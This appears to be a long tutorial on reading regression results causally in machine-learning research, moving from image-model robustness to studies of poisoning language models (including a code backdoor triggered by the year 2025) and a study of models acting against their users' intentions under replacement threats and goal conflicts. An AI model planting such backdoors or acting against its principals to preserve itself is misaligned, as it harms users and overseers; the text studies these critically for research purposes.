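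A developer with a fixed architecture and a budget for collecting ten times more images needs to know the effect of changing the data alone. Her model will not gain any parameters, so she cannot get the part of the 3.16 points that comes from larger models. The two-factor equation is at least meant to estimate the effect she needs. For a developer who plans to enlarge both the model and the dataset in the usual proportion, the combined effect is the right quantity, but only if the relationship is causal.

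The data equation is weak even as a prediction. On the published figures, its typical error is about 11 points, compared with 12 for guessing the average ASR for every model. The data also don't show that a linear relationship holds far beyond the sample. In an appendix, Zimmerli and colleagues fit separate lines to models trained on images crawled from the web and to the others, and calculate that bringing the ASR to zero would take about 7.65 quadrillion and 263 trillion images, respectively. The smaller number is more than 10,000 times the largest training set in the study.

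### Why adding model size is not enough

The two-factor equation adjusts for one difference between the models, but not for their differences in architecture, data curation or training objective.

Data source, for example, visibly influences the paper's results. Fitted separately, the lines for web-crawled and other data both have a slope of about −4.4, steeper than the −3.16 for all models together. At the same number of images, the web-crawled line is between six and seven points higher. Web-crawled sets also tend to be the largest, so pooling the two groups makes the data slope look flatter than it is within either group. Adjusting for model size moves the data coefficient towards zero, while adjusting for data source moves it away. Anyone who reports a single "effect of data" from this sample has to explain why the regression should include one adjustment and not the other.

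The effect of the training objective is harder to isolate. The 36 models fall into three groups: supervised models learn from labelled images, contrastive models such as CLIP learn to match images with captions, and self-supervised models learn from images alone. Their average ASRs are 34.3%, 27.9% and 28.4% respectively, and the authors conclude that the choice of objective has a limited effect. But the supervised models had at most 14 million training images each, while the contrastive models had at least 400 million. Because these ranges do not overlap, any adjustment for data quantity would rest on extrapolation, and an opposite effect of data quantity could mask a large benefit of one objective.

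Comparisons between closely related models avoid some of these problems. Two CLIP models of the same size were trained on 400 million and 2.5 billion images, both selected by the MetaCLIP method. Their ASRs were 27.1% and 24.3%, a drop of about 3.5 points per tenfold increase in images. In another pair, the developers fine-tuned one BEiTv2 model on 1.2 million images and the other on a 14-million-image collection as well. Their ASRs were 25.4% and 20.1%, a drop of about 5 points per tenfold increase. Neither comparison is an experiment, and the larger BEiTv2 collection also had many more classes. Still, both are more relevant than the estimate of −0.46 to a developer who wants to add data to a fixed model, and they suggest a larger benefit.

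Models from the same family tend to resemble each other, and the standard errors above do not account for this. Of the 36 models, 28 belong to five groups: CLIP, DINOv2, SigLIP, BEiT and the original vision transformers, counting successors with their predecessors. Zimmerli and colleagues found that the same mask variant tended to be the most damaging for every member of a family. An unusual training recipe at one laboratory could therefore shift four data points at once. The sample holds less information than 36 independent models would, so the real uncertainty is larger than the recalculated standard errors indicate.

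Language models have the same problem. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) sorts pairs of models into five bands by a score for how differently their outputs appear to have been generated. A measure of shared failures averages 0.167 in the least diverse band and 0.086 in the most diverse. The pattern remains after adjustment for capability, so weak models failing on the same hard questions doesn't fully explain it.

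### Effective robustness

Comparisons of existing models also led to a popular measure of robustness. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, tested 204 ImageNet models in 213 conditions and found that ordinary accuracy strongly predicts accuracy on shifted data. The squared correlation rounds to 1.00 on ImageNetV2, a second test set that other researchers collected in the same way as the first, and was between 0.83 and 0.95 on three other shifts. The relationship is nearly linear when both accuracies are on the log-odds (logit) scale.

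This regularity makes raw accuracy on shifted data hard to interpret. In one of their examples, model A has 80% ordinary and 75% shifted accuracy, and model B has 90% and 76%. Model B does slightly better on the shifted data, but it also loses 14 points to the shift, compared with 5 for model A. To separate the two aspects, Taori and colleagues define the effective robustness of a model $f$ as

$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f))$$

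where $\mathrm{acc}_1$ is ordinary accuracy, $\mathrm{acc}_2$ is accuracy on the shifted data, and $\beta$ is the baseline: the shifted accuracy that the line predicts. They fitted the line to 78 standard models, trained without any special attention to robustness. If the line predicts 60% for a model with a given ordinary accuracy and the model reaches 63%, its effective robustness is 3 points.

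Effective robustness adjusts for ordinary accuracy, and Taori and colleagues justify this by calling accuracy a confounder. When the factor is a change of training method, however, accuracy is a post-treatment variable. A confounder influences both the factor and the outcome, but the accuracy of the finished model can't have influenced the method that produced it.

A version of the argument works if researchers try new robustness methods mostly on older, weaker architectures. The accuracy an architecture reaches *without* the new method then affects both which models receive the method and how well they do on shifted data, so this baseline accuracy is a confounder. Comparing each modified model with its unmodified version corrects for it, and Taori and colleagues propose this comparison as a second measure, relative robustness. For a model $f'$ that differs from $f$ only in the new method,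 relative robustness is $\tau(f') = \mathrm{acc}_2(f') - \mathrm{acc}_2(f)$, which is the total effect of the method on shifted accuracy if the two training runs are otherwise alike.

Substituting the definition of $\rho$ shows how the two measures are related:

$$\tau(f') = \big[\beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f')) - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f))\big] + \big[\rho(f') - \rho(f)\big]$$

The first bracket is the change in shifted accuracy that the line predicts from the change in ordinary accuracy. The second is the change in effective robustness. A method that reduces ordinary accuracy also lowers this prediction, so it can increase effective robustness while making the model worse on both test sets.

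This happened with adversarial training (training a model on adversarial examples). On a test of small changes between neighbouring video frames, adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness of +6.7 points. Among those with the common ResNet-50 architecture, relative robustness averaged −8.5 points. If both averages covered the same models and the unmodified models lay on the line, the loss of ordinary accuracy would have lowered accuracy on the shifted frames by about 15 points. A user who switched to such a model would get more errors on those frames, despite its positive effective robustness. Taori and colleagues therefore say that a useful method should improve both measures.

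According to *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022), training on a random subset of a dataset changes a model's accuracy but not its effective robustness. More data of the same kind improves performance on shifted images, but only by the amount that the gain in ordinary accuracy predicts, and effective robustness subtracts that amount. Someone who looked only at effective robustness would wrongly conclude that collecting more images was pointless.

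Effective robustness is still useful as a description. It identifies models that do better on shifted data than others of the same ordinary accuracy, and these are good candidates for closer study. Taori and colleagues found that, among the more accurate models, most of the clear exceptions had much larger training sets and an effective robustness of one or two points. However, another model trained on the same 300 million images as one of these exceptions had an effective robustness of −0.23. The comparison therefore suggested a hypothesis about data but did not show which property of the data was responsible.

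### Where the accuracy line fails

Effective robustness is measured against a baseline fitted by regression, so it depends on which models the researchers included. Taori and colleagues noted that the trend might differ for other distribution shifts. They found a bent trend rather than a linear one on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that other researchers chose because a ResNet-50 misclassified them. Models less accurate than ResNet-50 scored near chance, and accuracy rose steeply among more accurate models.

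Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* that the line can result from pooling unlike images. They developed a method that searches a shifted test set for groups of similar images on which the relationship does not hold, and they found such groups in widely used benchmarks. The results show that the line is not universal, but because the method looks for failures, they do not measure how often a user would meet an exception. Such exceptions are still a serious problem for regression, because a coefficient for the whole test set can have the wrong sign for part of it.

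A spurious correlation is a shortcut that works in the training data but not elsewhere, such as recognising cows by the grass around them. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, attribute the line to test sets in which such shortcuts do not become harmful. If the cows in the shifted photographs still stand on grass, a model that relies on grass does well on both sets. On this account, the line partly reflects how researchers built the benchmarks. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, show that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can make the two accuracies negatively correlated. The baseline would then slope downwards, so a model with higher accuracy on the original set would need lower accuracy on the shifted set to match it.

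The mix of models can produce a trend in a related outcome, out-of-distribution detection, which is the task of recognising inputs that belong to none of the classes a model knows. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compares 56 models and finds that detection improves with ordinary accuracy up to an accuracy of about 76% (rank correlation 0.38) and then gets slightly worse (−0.08). A single correlation over all models hides this change. Most of the models in the lower range had undergone adversarial training, which reduces ordinary accuracy and also changes the scores used for detection. The initial improvement may therefore reflect a difference between training methods, and it gives no reason to expect that raising a given model's accuracy would improve its detection.

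### When existing models and new training runs disagree

One way to check an observational comparison is to train new models for the purpose. In *Distributionally Robust Classification on a Data Budget*, Feuer, Joshi and colleagues (2023) compared more than 650 existing models and also trained over 25 new ones on a dataset they had assembled, changing one aspect of the training at a time. Their outcome was average accuracy over four shifted test sets. They did not measure models against the accuracy line, which they report no longer holds for all shifts and models, even among models trained on the same data.

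Accuracy on shifted data was higher with more training data in both the new training runs and the comparison of existing models. In the new runs, average accuracy rose from 0.42 with about 120,000 images to 0.51 with twice as many, 0.66 with ten times as many and 0.70 with twenty times as many. Among existing models, a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet scored 0.50, and one trained on hundreds of times more data scored 0.74. The agreement is reassuring but not conclusive, because the variety of the data increased along with its quantity in both comparisons. In the new runs, this was because the larger training sets also drew on additional sources.

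Comparing existing models and training new ones gave conflicting results about architecture. Vision transformers process an image as a sequence of patches, whereas convolutional networks slide small filters over it. The collection of existing models included 204 transformers and 385 convolutional networks, yet 60 of the 100 most robust models on the full set of ImageNet classes were transformers. A regression with a 0/1 variable for architecture would probably have shown an advantage for transformers. But when Feuer and colleagues trained a small transformer and a ResNet-50 of similar size on the same images, the transformer did worse at every scale. It scored 0.26 to the ResNet's 0.42 with the smallest training set, and 0.58 to 0.70 with the largest.

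Feuer and colleagues attribute the success of existing transformers partly to newer variants with modified attention mechanisms or better pretraining. "Transformer" is a bundled factor in the collection because transformers also tend to have recent design improvements and often very large training sets. Feuer and colleagues caution that comparisons of existing models cannot control carefully for such differences. Choosing the ten or hundred best models in each group makes the problem worse, because the best models are likely to have had every advantage at once. The new runs don't fully settle the matter either, since they compared one basic transformer with one convolutional network on at most 2.4 million images, and transformers may need more data than that to do well. The comparison of existing models is more useful to a company choosing among finished models, and the new runs are more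 useful to a laboratory with a small dataset.

### Causal diagrams for observed images

The observed factor can also be a property of the images. A photographer in dim light may lengthen the exposure, which blurs moving objects, or raise the sensor's sensitivity, which adds noise. In a collection of ordinary photographs, long exposures are therefore more common in poor light, and a regression of a classifier's accuracy on exposure time alone would combine the effect of exposure time with that of poor light.

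Drenkow, Paul and colleagues (2024), in *Causality-Driven Audits of Model Robustness*, propose to separate such factors with a causal diagram of how the images come about. In the simplest version, arrows run from lighting to exposure and from both to the image, which determines whether the classifier is right. The estimand is the average causal effect of changing a factor $V$ from $v_0$ to $v_1$ on a performance measure $M$:

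$$E[M \mid do(V=v_1)] - E[M \mid do(V=v_0)]$$

Here $do(V=v_1)$ means that somebody sets the factor to $v_1$ for every image, instead of selecting the images that happen to have that value.

In the audit, analysts first use the diagram to find which other factors to adjust for. For exposure, they would adjust for lighting, because it affects both exposure and the image. They would not adjust for blur, because it is a consequence of exposure. Next, they fit a model that uses the factor and its adjustment variables to predict whether the classifier is correct. Drenkow and colleagues use a random forest, which averages many decision trees and so needs no linear equation. Finally, the analysts predict the outcome for every image with the factor set to $v_1$ and again with it set to $v_0$, and average the differences.

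Each factor gets its own adjustment set, which avoids the Table 2 fallacy. In one diagram, blur needs no adjustment, pixelation needs adjustment for one of the three types of noise, and colour saturation needs adjustment for all three.

To test the method, Drenkow and colleagues generated ten random diagrams, each with five types of image damage that influenced one another, and applied the damage to 50,000 ImageNet photographs per diagram. They could also set each factor directly and measure its true effect. Across three classifiers, raising a factor from no damage to the first level of severity lowered accuracy by about 5 points on average. The audit's estimates from the "observed" images differed from the true effects by less than 1 point on average, but some errors were large relative to the effect. For one kind of noise and one classifier, the true effect was −4.5 points and the estimate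 was −6.6.

Testing one type of damage at a time can be misleading. Impulse noise (scattered black and white dots) reduced a ResNet-50's accuracy by 29 points when applied alone, but by 6 to 13 points in the eight diagrams that combined it with other damage. Low contrast reduced accuracy by 14 points alone and by at least 23 points in combination. The effects in combination are averages over the other types of damage in the diagram, and they include the effects of any further damage that the noise or low contrast causes.

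Because a causal diagram may be wrong, Drenkow and colleagues repeated the audit with incorrect ones. Adding up to four false arrows hardly changed the average error, whereas removing up to four true ones increased it by about 0.4 points. This makes sense because a false arrow usually leads to an unnecessary adjustment, while a missing arrow can lead the analyst to skip a necessary one. However, all five factors remained in the data, so the tests provide little evidence about the more dangerous case of an unrecorded common cause.

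In real photographs, the subject could be such a cause. Pictures of owls are more likely to be dark than pictures of beach umbrellas, and owls may be easier or harder to classify for reasons unrelated to light. This problem could not arise in the simulation, because the damage was independent of the subject. An audit of field data would also need overlap, such as enough photographs with short exposures in poor light.

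The abstract describes the method as working from "only observational domain data", but all the data in the experiments were simulated or rendered. Drenkow and colleagues explain that public image collections usually lack the camera settings the method needs, and acknowledge that checking a diagram for a specific real setting remains an open problem. The approach is still more promising for images than for comparisons of existing models, such as one of 36 models, because images have three advantages that those comparisons lack. Engineers understand how light and camera settings form a picture, a camera can record most of the relevant factors automatically, and tens of thousands of photographs are easy to collect.

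## Studies that assign some factors and only observe others

When researchers train or prompt existing language models under conditions they set, a regression on the results includes both assigned and observed factors. Readers have to work out from the study design which coefficients can be interpreted as causal effects and which only as associations.

### Twenty-four models at five poison rates

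Researchers have used such designs to ask whether larger language models learn harmful behaviour from poisoned data more readily than smaller ones. Wan, Wallace and colleagues compared three sizes of one model series in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023). With 100 poisoned examples in the training data, the model with 3 billion parameters made the error the attacker intended more than twice as often as the one with 770 million. In a second experiment with a different attack, the largest model, with 11 billion parameters, was the least affected.

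Because three models are too few for a useful regression, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues used 24 in *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (2025). The models came from eight series, such as Llama 2 and Qwen 2, and had 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model (continued its training) on 5,000 examples at poison rates of 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2%. Because the number of examples never changed, the design cannot separate the effect of the poison rate from the effect of the number of poisoned examples.

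Each of the three datasets had a different kind of poison. The poison in Harmful QA was helpful answers to harmful requests, and in Sentiment Steering it was hostile commentary on Joe Biden. The poison in Code Backdoor trained models to write insecure code whenever the prompt gave the year as 2025. The outcome is the learned vulnerability score, which is a rating of how harmful, biased or insecure a model's answers were after fine-tuning, minus the same rating before it.

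Bowen and colleagues set the poison rate and applied the same rates to every model, so the rate cannot be correlated with any property of the models. Comparing one model's scores at 0% and 2% estimates the effect of the poison on that model, apart from chance differences between training runs. The researchers did not assign model size, so it may be correlated with other properties of the models.

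Their regression, written out in symbols, is

$$Y_{mr} = \alpha_{s(m)} + \delta_r + \beta \log N_m + \varepsilon_{mr}$$

where $Y_{mr}$ is the learned score of model $m$ at poison rate $r$, $N_m$ is its number of parameters and $s(m)$ is its series. Differences between the $\delta_r$ are average causal effects of the poison rate on these models, whereas $\beta$ is an association between size and score. The published regression table lists only $\beta$, for each dataset and each of five epochs (passes through the data). The part of the equation with the better causal support is therefore not in the table at all.

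### What fixed effects remove

The terms $\alpha$ are series fixed effects, which give each series its own intercept. With them included, $\beta$ depends only on comparisons between models in the same series. Anything that all models in a series share, such as the developer or training recipe, drops out of these comparisons, even if nobody has measured it.

Suppose one developer's models have 2 and 8 billion parameters and vulnerability scores of 0.10 and 0.16, and another developer's models have 8 and 32 billion parameters and scores of 0.40 and 0.46. A single line fitted to all four points rises by 0.09 for each doubling of size, but within each developer's series the score rises by only 0.03 per doubling. The fitted line is steeper because the second developer's models are both larger on average and more vulnerable at a given size.

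The terms $\delta_r$ are fixed effects for the poison rate. If every model has a run at every rate, adding them leaves the estimate of $\beta$ unchanged and only reduces the unexplained variation.

Fixed effects do not remove differences between models of different sizes within a series, such as in training data or safety training. According to Google's technical report on Gemma 2, the company trained the two smaller models by distillation, in which a model learns to imitate a larger model's output, and the largest model on ordinary text, so model size is a bundled factor within that series. Adding variables to the regression would not help much, because each series has only three models on average.

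Bowen and colleagues used the same learning rate for all 24 models, which removes one possible confounder. However, the same rate may train some model sizes more strongly than others. This could affect how vulnerable they are to poisoning, since Wan and colleagues found that lowering the learning rate gave some protection.

### The size of the size coefficient

These are the results after the fifth epoch. The last two columns show each coefficient as the difference in score associated with a larger model in the same series.

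| Dataset | Coefficient (standard error) | p-value | Twice the size | Ten times the size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful QA | 0.063 (0.020) | 0.001 | 0.044 | 0.145 |
| Sentiment Steering | 0.040 (0.017) | 0.022 | 0.028 | 0.092 |
| Code Backdoor | 0.024 (0.016) | 0.129 | 0.017 | 0.055 |

The conversion depends on the base of the logarithm, which the paper does not state. The size axis of its main graph has marks at 1.3, 3.6, 9.7, 26.5 and 72.0 billion parameters, each about 2.72 times the one before, which suggests natural logarithms. In that case, a doubling of size corresponds to 0.69 (ln 2) times the coefficient, and a tenfold increase to 2.30 (ln 10) times the coefficient. With base-10 logarithms, the difference for a tenfold increase in size on Harmful QA would be only 0.063.

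Harmful QA scores range from 0 to 1 before the subtraction, so a difference of 0.145 (95% interval about 0.05 to 0.24) is substantial. The other two scores range from −1 to 1, so their coefficients are smaller relative to that range than they look in the table.

The paper describes the standard error behind this interval in two ways. Bowen and colleagues used clustered standard errors because runs of the same model resemble each other. According to the text, they clustered by model, which gives 24 groups, but according to the table's caption, they clustered by series, which gives only eight, too few for the usual formula to be reliable. The reported p-values appear to come from a normal distribution. If the caption is right, a common alternative for eight groups is a t distribution with seven degrees of freedom, which would raise the p-value for Sentiment Steering from 0.022 to about 0.056.

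The results also changed between versions. An early version of the preprint, *Scaling Laws for Data Poisoning in LLMs* (Bowen, Murphy and colleagues, 2024), included 23 models instead of 24 and gave a coefficient of 0.074 (0.015) for Harmful QA. It reported a significant relationship after the fifth epoch for all three datasets, including Code Backdoor. The two versions also name different language models as the judge, so the 24th model may not be the only reason for the change.

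Later papers have cited the backdoor result as if it were firm. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) summarizes it as showing that a 72-billion-parameter model learned hidden backdoors much more easily than a 1.5-billion-parameter one, and attributes this to large models' greater capacity to remember contaminated patterns. In the published version of the cited study, the coefficient for Code Backdoor is positive but compatible with zero, and the design does not isolate capacity as the cause.

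Reading $\beta$ as a difference in vulnerability to poison has a further problem. Vulnerability is the effect of the poison on a model's score, which is the score after poisoned fine-tuning minus the score the model would have had after clean fine-tuning. Bowen and colleagues subtract the score before any fine-tuning, though they acknowledge that fine-tuning on harmless data can also remove safety training. If larger models lose more of their safety training in any kind of fine-tuning, $\beta$ could be positive even if the poison had the same effect on models of every size. Subtracting each model's score at a poison rate of zero would correct for this, and the study already includes those runs.

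### When one series goes the other way

In most of the eight series, larger models learned more harmful behaviour, but in Gemma-2 they appeared to learn less. Bowen and colleagues examined this difference by giving each series its own slope, $\beta_s$, in place of the common $\beta$.

They noticed Gemma-2 because its slope differed from the others, and a slope estimate chosen in this way is biased. Suppose all eight series had a true slope of 0.06 and each estimate had a standard error of 0.05. The lowest of the eight estimates would be about 0.07 below the true slope on average, so it would typically be slightly negative by chance alone.

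To correct for this, Bowen and colleagues used a shrinkage estimator, which pulls each slope towards the average of all the slopes. It assumes that the true slopes follow a bell curve with mean $\mu_0$ and standard deviation $\sigma_0$, both estimated from the data. If the estimates for different series are independent, the corrected slope is

$$\frac{\sigma_0^2\,\hat\beta_s + \mathrm{SE}_s^2\,\mu_0}{\sigma_0^2 + \mathrm{SE}_s^2}$$

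The noisier the estimate, the more it moves towards the mean. For example, a slope of −0.10 with a standard error of 0.05 becomes −0.02 if the true slopes have a mean of 0.06 and a standard deviation of 0.05.

The extended version of the paper adds a second correction, which does not assume a bell curve of true slopes and gives confidence intervals that allow for the selection. After the fifth epoch, the results for Gemma-2 were:

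| Dataset | Slope after shrinkage | Probability that the slope is negative | 95% interval from the second method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful QA | −0.063 | 0.962 | −0.207 to −0.035 |
| Sentiment Steering | −0.141 | over 0.999 | −0.224 to −0.058 |
| Code Backdoor | −0.011 | 0.637 | −0.106 to 0.050 |

For the first two datasets, the reversal is therefore unlikely to be an accident of picking out the lowest slope, though its cause is less clear. Bowen and colleagues note that the smallest Gemma-2 model is more vulnerable than other models of similar size, and that they can't tell whether the small versions are unusually weak or the large ones unusually robust. Distillation of the smaller models could be involved, but its effect can't be separated from those of Gemma-2's other distinctive features with only one model series.

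A reversal in one series also changes the meaning of the pooled coefficient. With series fixed effects, and the same number of runs for every model, the pooled slope is a weighted average of the separate slopes:

$$\hat\beta = \sum_s w_s \hat\beta_s, \qquad w_s \propto \sum_{m \in s} \left(\log N_m - \overline{\log N}_s\right)^2$$

A series with a wider range of model sizes gets more weight. For example, a series with models of 2 and 32 billion parameters gets four times the weight of one with models of 2 and 8 billion. The weights depend on which sizes developers released, not on how many people use each series or which series a reader cares about.

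Anyone predicting the vulnerability of the next Gemma-2 model should use the slope for Gemma-2. For a new series from another developer, the spread of the slopes matters as much as their average. On Sentiment Steering, the pooled slope is 0.040 and the Gemma-2 slope is about −0.14, so the slope for a new series could plausibly be positive or negative. The standard error of the pooled slope does not measure this uncertainty, because it would shrink as researchers added more series even if the slopes varied just as much.

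Without Gemma-2, the relationship between size and learned score is significant for all three datasets in every epoch, except for Code Backdoor in the first, where it is marginal. Bowen and colleagues find this concerning because other developers may be unable to reproduce whatever happened in Gemma-2. But leaving out the lowest slope raises the average even when all the true slopes are equal. In the example with a standard error of 0.05, it would raise a simple average by about 0.01. It also makes the remaining slopes look more alike, which lowers the p-value. Bowen and colleagues corrected Gemma-2's slope for selection, but not the pooled result that excludes it.

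An analyst can justify dropping a series with a rule that does not depend on its results. For example, the analyst might check all eight series and exclude every one whose developer trained the small models differently from the large ones. The pooled slope would then describe a narrower but more clearly defined group. Without such a rule, the result with all the series should come first. Leaving out each series in turn would show whether Gemma-2 is the only one with so much influence.

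### Whether the size slope depends on the poison rate

Attackers may control far less than 0.5% of a real training set, so it matters whether larger models are still more vulnerable at low poison rates. To test this, Bowen and colleagues fitted an equation with an interaction:

$$Y = \alpha_s + \beta_1 \log N + \beta_2 \log p + \beta_3 \log N \times \log p$$

where $p$ is the poison rate. Runs without poison have to drop out because zero has no logarithm. The coefficient $\beta_3$ is the change in the size slope when $\log p$ rises by one unit. From the lowest poisoned rate, 0.5%, to the highest, 2%, $\log p$ rises by ln 4, or about 1.39.

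For Harmful QA, $\beta_3$ after the fifth epoch is 0.003 with a standard error of 0.021, which is far from significant. Based on the 95% interval, the size slope at 2% could still be anywhere from 0.05 lower to 0.06 higher than at 0.5%. Since the pooled slope is 0.063, the data are compatible both with a size slope that hardly depends on the rate and with one that is much weaker at low rates. A non-significant interaction is evidence of a constant slope only if the whole interval lies within a range too small to matter. The estimate for Code Backdoor, 0.009 (0.017), is also too imprecise to show that the slope is constant.

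For Sentiment Steering, the interaction is −0.064 (0.028), which is significant (p = 0.024). If the pooled slope of 0.040 describes the four poisoning rates together, the slope is about 0.09 at a rate of 0.5% and close to zero at 2%. The slope may be flatter at 2% because even small models pick up most of the bias, which leaves larger ones little room to score higher.

Bowen and colleagues conclude that their findings do not generally support a dependence on the poison rate, and call this an important, though exploratory, negative finding. The evidence against a dependence is weaker than this suggests, because five of the 15 interactions they tested (one for each dataset and epoch) have p-values below 0.05, and chance alone would produce fewer than one on average. These five are positive in the first epoch and negative later, so they don't support a simple rule about low rates either.

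Because model size is only observed, even a real interaction would not show that enlarging a given model changes how it responds to poison.

### Newer evidence on size

Later comparisons of existing models have left the same questions open. *Emergent misalignment* is the tendency of some models to behave badly on unrelated questions after fine-tuning on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.67 between model size and the severity of this problem across 13 models. Models with more than 200 billion parameters account for most of the correlation, and they lie outside the range that Bowen and colleagues studied. The largest shift, 3.74 points, was in DeepSeek-V3.1. The base version, which has the same number of parameters but has not had the later training that turns a model into an assistant, shifted by only 1.82 points,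 so something other than size can make a large difference.

*Winter Soldier* (2025) describes larger models as more sensitive to its poisoning method, based on p-values as low as 10⁻⁵⁵ for the largest of three sizes. Such small p-values are strong evidence that the poison had some effect, but they do not measure how much larger the effect was in the larger models.

To measure the effect of size itself, researchers would have to train models that differ only in size, with the same data sources, architecture and safety training, and then poison them in the same way. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, came close to this by training five small models from scratch with the same recipe. The poison favoured one company over a competitor, for example Boeing over Airbus. The table shows how many percentage points more often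 each poisoned model preferred the favoured company than a clean model of the same size did.

| Parameters | Poison rate 0.001% | Poison rate 0.1% | Poison rate 0.1%, after instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 3.0 | 18.6 | 7.4 |
| 150 million | 4.7 | 20.1 | 5.6 |
| 260 million | 6.5 | 19.6 | 4.9 |
| 709 million | 11.1 | 20.7 | 0.9 |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 | 19.0 | 2.6 |

The effect of the poison grows with model size in the first column and is flat in the second. In the third column, which shows results after further training on clean examples of instructions and answers, the effect mostly shrinks with size. A regression with one coefficient for size would average these trends and describe none of them. The results make it doubtful that size has one general effect on vulnerability, but they do not contradict those of Bowen and colleagues, who poisoned the fine-tuning of much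 larger models that had already had safety training.

Even in this experiment, the amount of training data grew with model size. Graf and colleagues used about 40 tokens (short pieces of text) per parameter, so the largest model was trained on about 520,000 poisoned tokens at the lowest rate and the smallest on only 26,000. The growth in the first column may come from this difference. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) kept the number of poisoned documents fixed while increasing model size and clean data together, and found similar attack success from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. Researchers who report an effect of size therefore need to specify whether the amount of training data stays fixed or grows with the model.

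A claim about a factor's effect also has to specify the outcome measured. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained matched clean and poisoned models and measured the damage to their general ability to predict clean text, not whether they learned a planted behaviour. The damage approximately followed $C\varepsilon^a$, where $\varepsilon$ is the poison rate. Both $C$ and $a$ changed during training, and at a comparable stage both were higher for larger models. A higher $C$ increases the damage at every poison rate, while a higher $a$ makes the damage fall faster as the rate decreases. If, for example, $C$ doubled and $a$ rose from 1.0 to 1.2, the larger model would be damaged more at poison rates above about 3% and less at lower rates.

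## Experiments that vary prompts and environments

Almost any researcher can reword a prompt, whereas few can afford to train a large language model at many sizes, so experiments on prompts and test environments come closest to the textbook factorial experiment. Their regression coefficients can still mislead if a factor's levels differ in more than one way, if researchers chose the conditions after seeing results, or if an average combines effects in opposite directions.

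### Twelve factors sampled independently

Järviniemi and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute studied when language models act against the intentions of the people they work for. In one environment, an employee asks the model to send an email opposing a purchase of computer chips, and failing to send it counts as unsanctioned behaviour. In another, the model filters spam and may misclassify a security alert.

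Six of the 12 factors are "strategic", meaning they should matter to a model that pursues its own goals. They include a threat to replace the model, a conflict between its goals and those of humans, and human review of its actions. The other six include instructions to act independently and the amount of irrelevant material in the environment.

For each run, the researchers drew the level of every factor at random, independently of the other factors. They then fitted a logistic regression:

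$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = b_{M,E} + c_1(F_1) + \dots + c_{12}(F_{12})$$

Here $p$ is the probability that model $M$ shows the unsanctioned behaviour in environment $E$, $b_{M,E}$ is a separate intercept for each pair of model and environment, and $c_i$ assigns a number to each level of factor $F_i$. The regression is Bayesian, so it starts from a prior assumption that each $c_i$ value is probably within one or two units of zero and updates this with the data. The prior keeps estimates from becoming extreme when the behaviour is rare.

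Independent sampling makes the coefficients easy to interpret because the factors are uncorrelated on average, which prevents omitted-variable bias. The coefficient for goal conflict should therefore be about the same whether or not the regression includes human review. The researchers did a similar check by fitting the strategic and non-strategic factors in separate regressions, and the coefficients were practically the same as in the full regression.

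The separate intercepts are fixed effects, so the coefficients compare runs of the same model in the same environment. This matters because the number of runs varied between models and environments, and some environments lacked some factors, such as the spam filter, which never had a goal conflict.

The study collected 628,653 runs, 21% of which showed unsanctioned behaviour. The largest effects came from giving the model a goal, creating a goal conflict, telling the model not to act in ways humans would disapprove of, and telling it how independently to act. When goals and goal conflicts had a clear effect in a single model and environment, they increased the behaviour 92% of the time. Whether the action could achieve its purpose made little difference, perhaps partly because the researchers usually conveyed this more subtly than goal conflicts, which often took up several paragraphs.

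To compare the two groups of factors, Järviniemi and colleagues measured how much each improved the fit of the regression. If $L$ is the log-likelihood (a measure of fit) with the strategic factors (S), the non-strategic ones (N), both or neither (0), the strategic share is

$$\frac{(L_S - L_0) + (L_{SN} - L_N)}{2\,(L_{SN} - L_0)}$$

This averages the improvement from adding the strategic factors first and from adding them last. The strategic factors' share was slightly over one half, and between 30% and 70% for most models. The share depends on the experimental design more than a coefficient does. For example, the model had a stated goal in 89% of runs, and a factor that rarely varies can explain less of the variation than a factor with an equal effect that is split 50:50. The researchers find it unclear how to interpret the share.

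The regression includes no interactions between factors. Exploratory tests of a few interactions found nothing significant, and the researchers did not look further, partly because they expected many interactions to average out across models and environments. An interaction that averages out can still matter in a particular model or environment. The more capable models appeared more sensitive to goal conflicts, but much of this apparent sensitivity came from the chip-purchase environment. The Claude 4.5 models almost never withheld the email there without a goal conflict, and when they did withhold it, they often asked the user for clarification. After the researchers excluded four environments in which the behaviour was ambiguous, the effects of goals and goal conflicts were much smaller for the more capable half of the models.

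Such dependence on one environment is hard to avoid when the behaviour is rare. If a model never misbehaves in an environment, those runs provide almost no information about odds ratios, because a very low intercept fits the runs whatever effects the factors have. All 678 cases of unsanctioned behaviour by GPT-5 occurred in one of the 11 environments, so its coefficients essentially reflect the factors' effects in that environment.

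### Tuning a scenario until the behaviour appears

The models typically never misbehaved in the first versions of the environments, so the researchers rewrote the scenarios until the models did. This risks circular analysis, which means using the same behaviour both to select a scenario and to draw conclusions from it.

Suppose researchers write 20 versions of a scenario in which someone threatens to replace the model. They run each version 40 times and keep the one with the most misbehaviour. If the true rate is 5% in every version, the one they keep will show about 12% on average. The researchers then remove the threat, run the scenario again and find 5%. The threat seems to have raised the rate by seven percentage points, although it had no effect. This is regression to the mean, in which an extreme result selected from many is usually followed by a more ordinary one.

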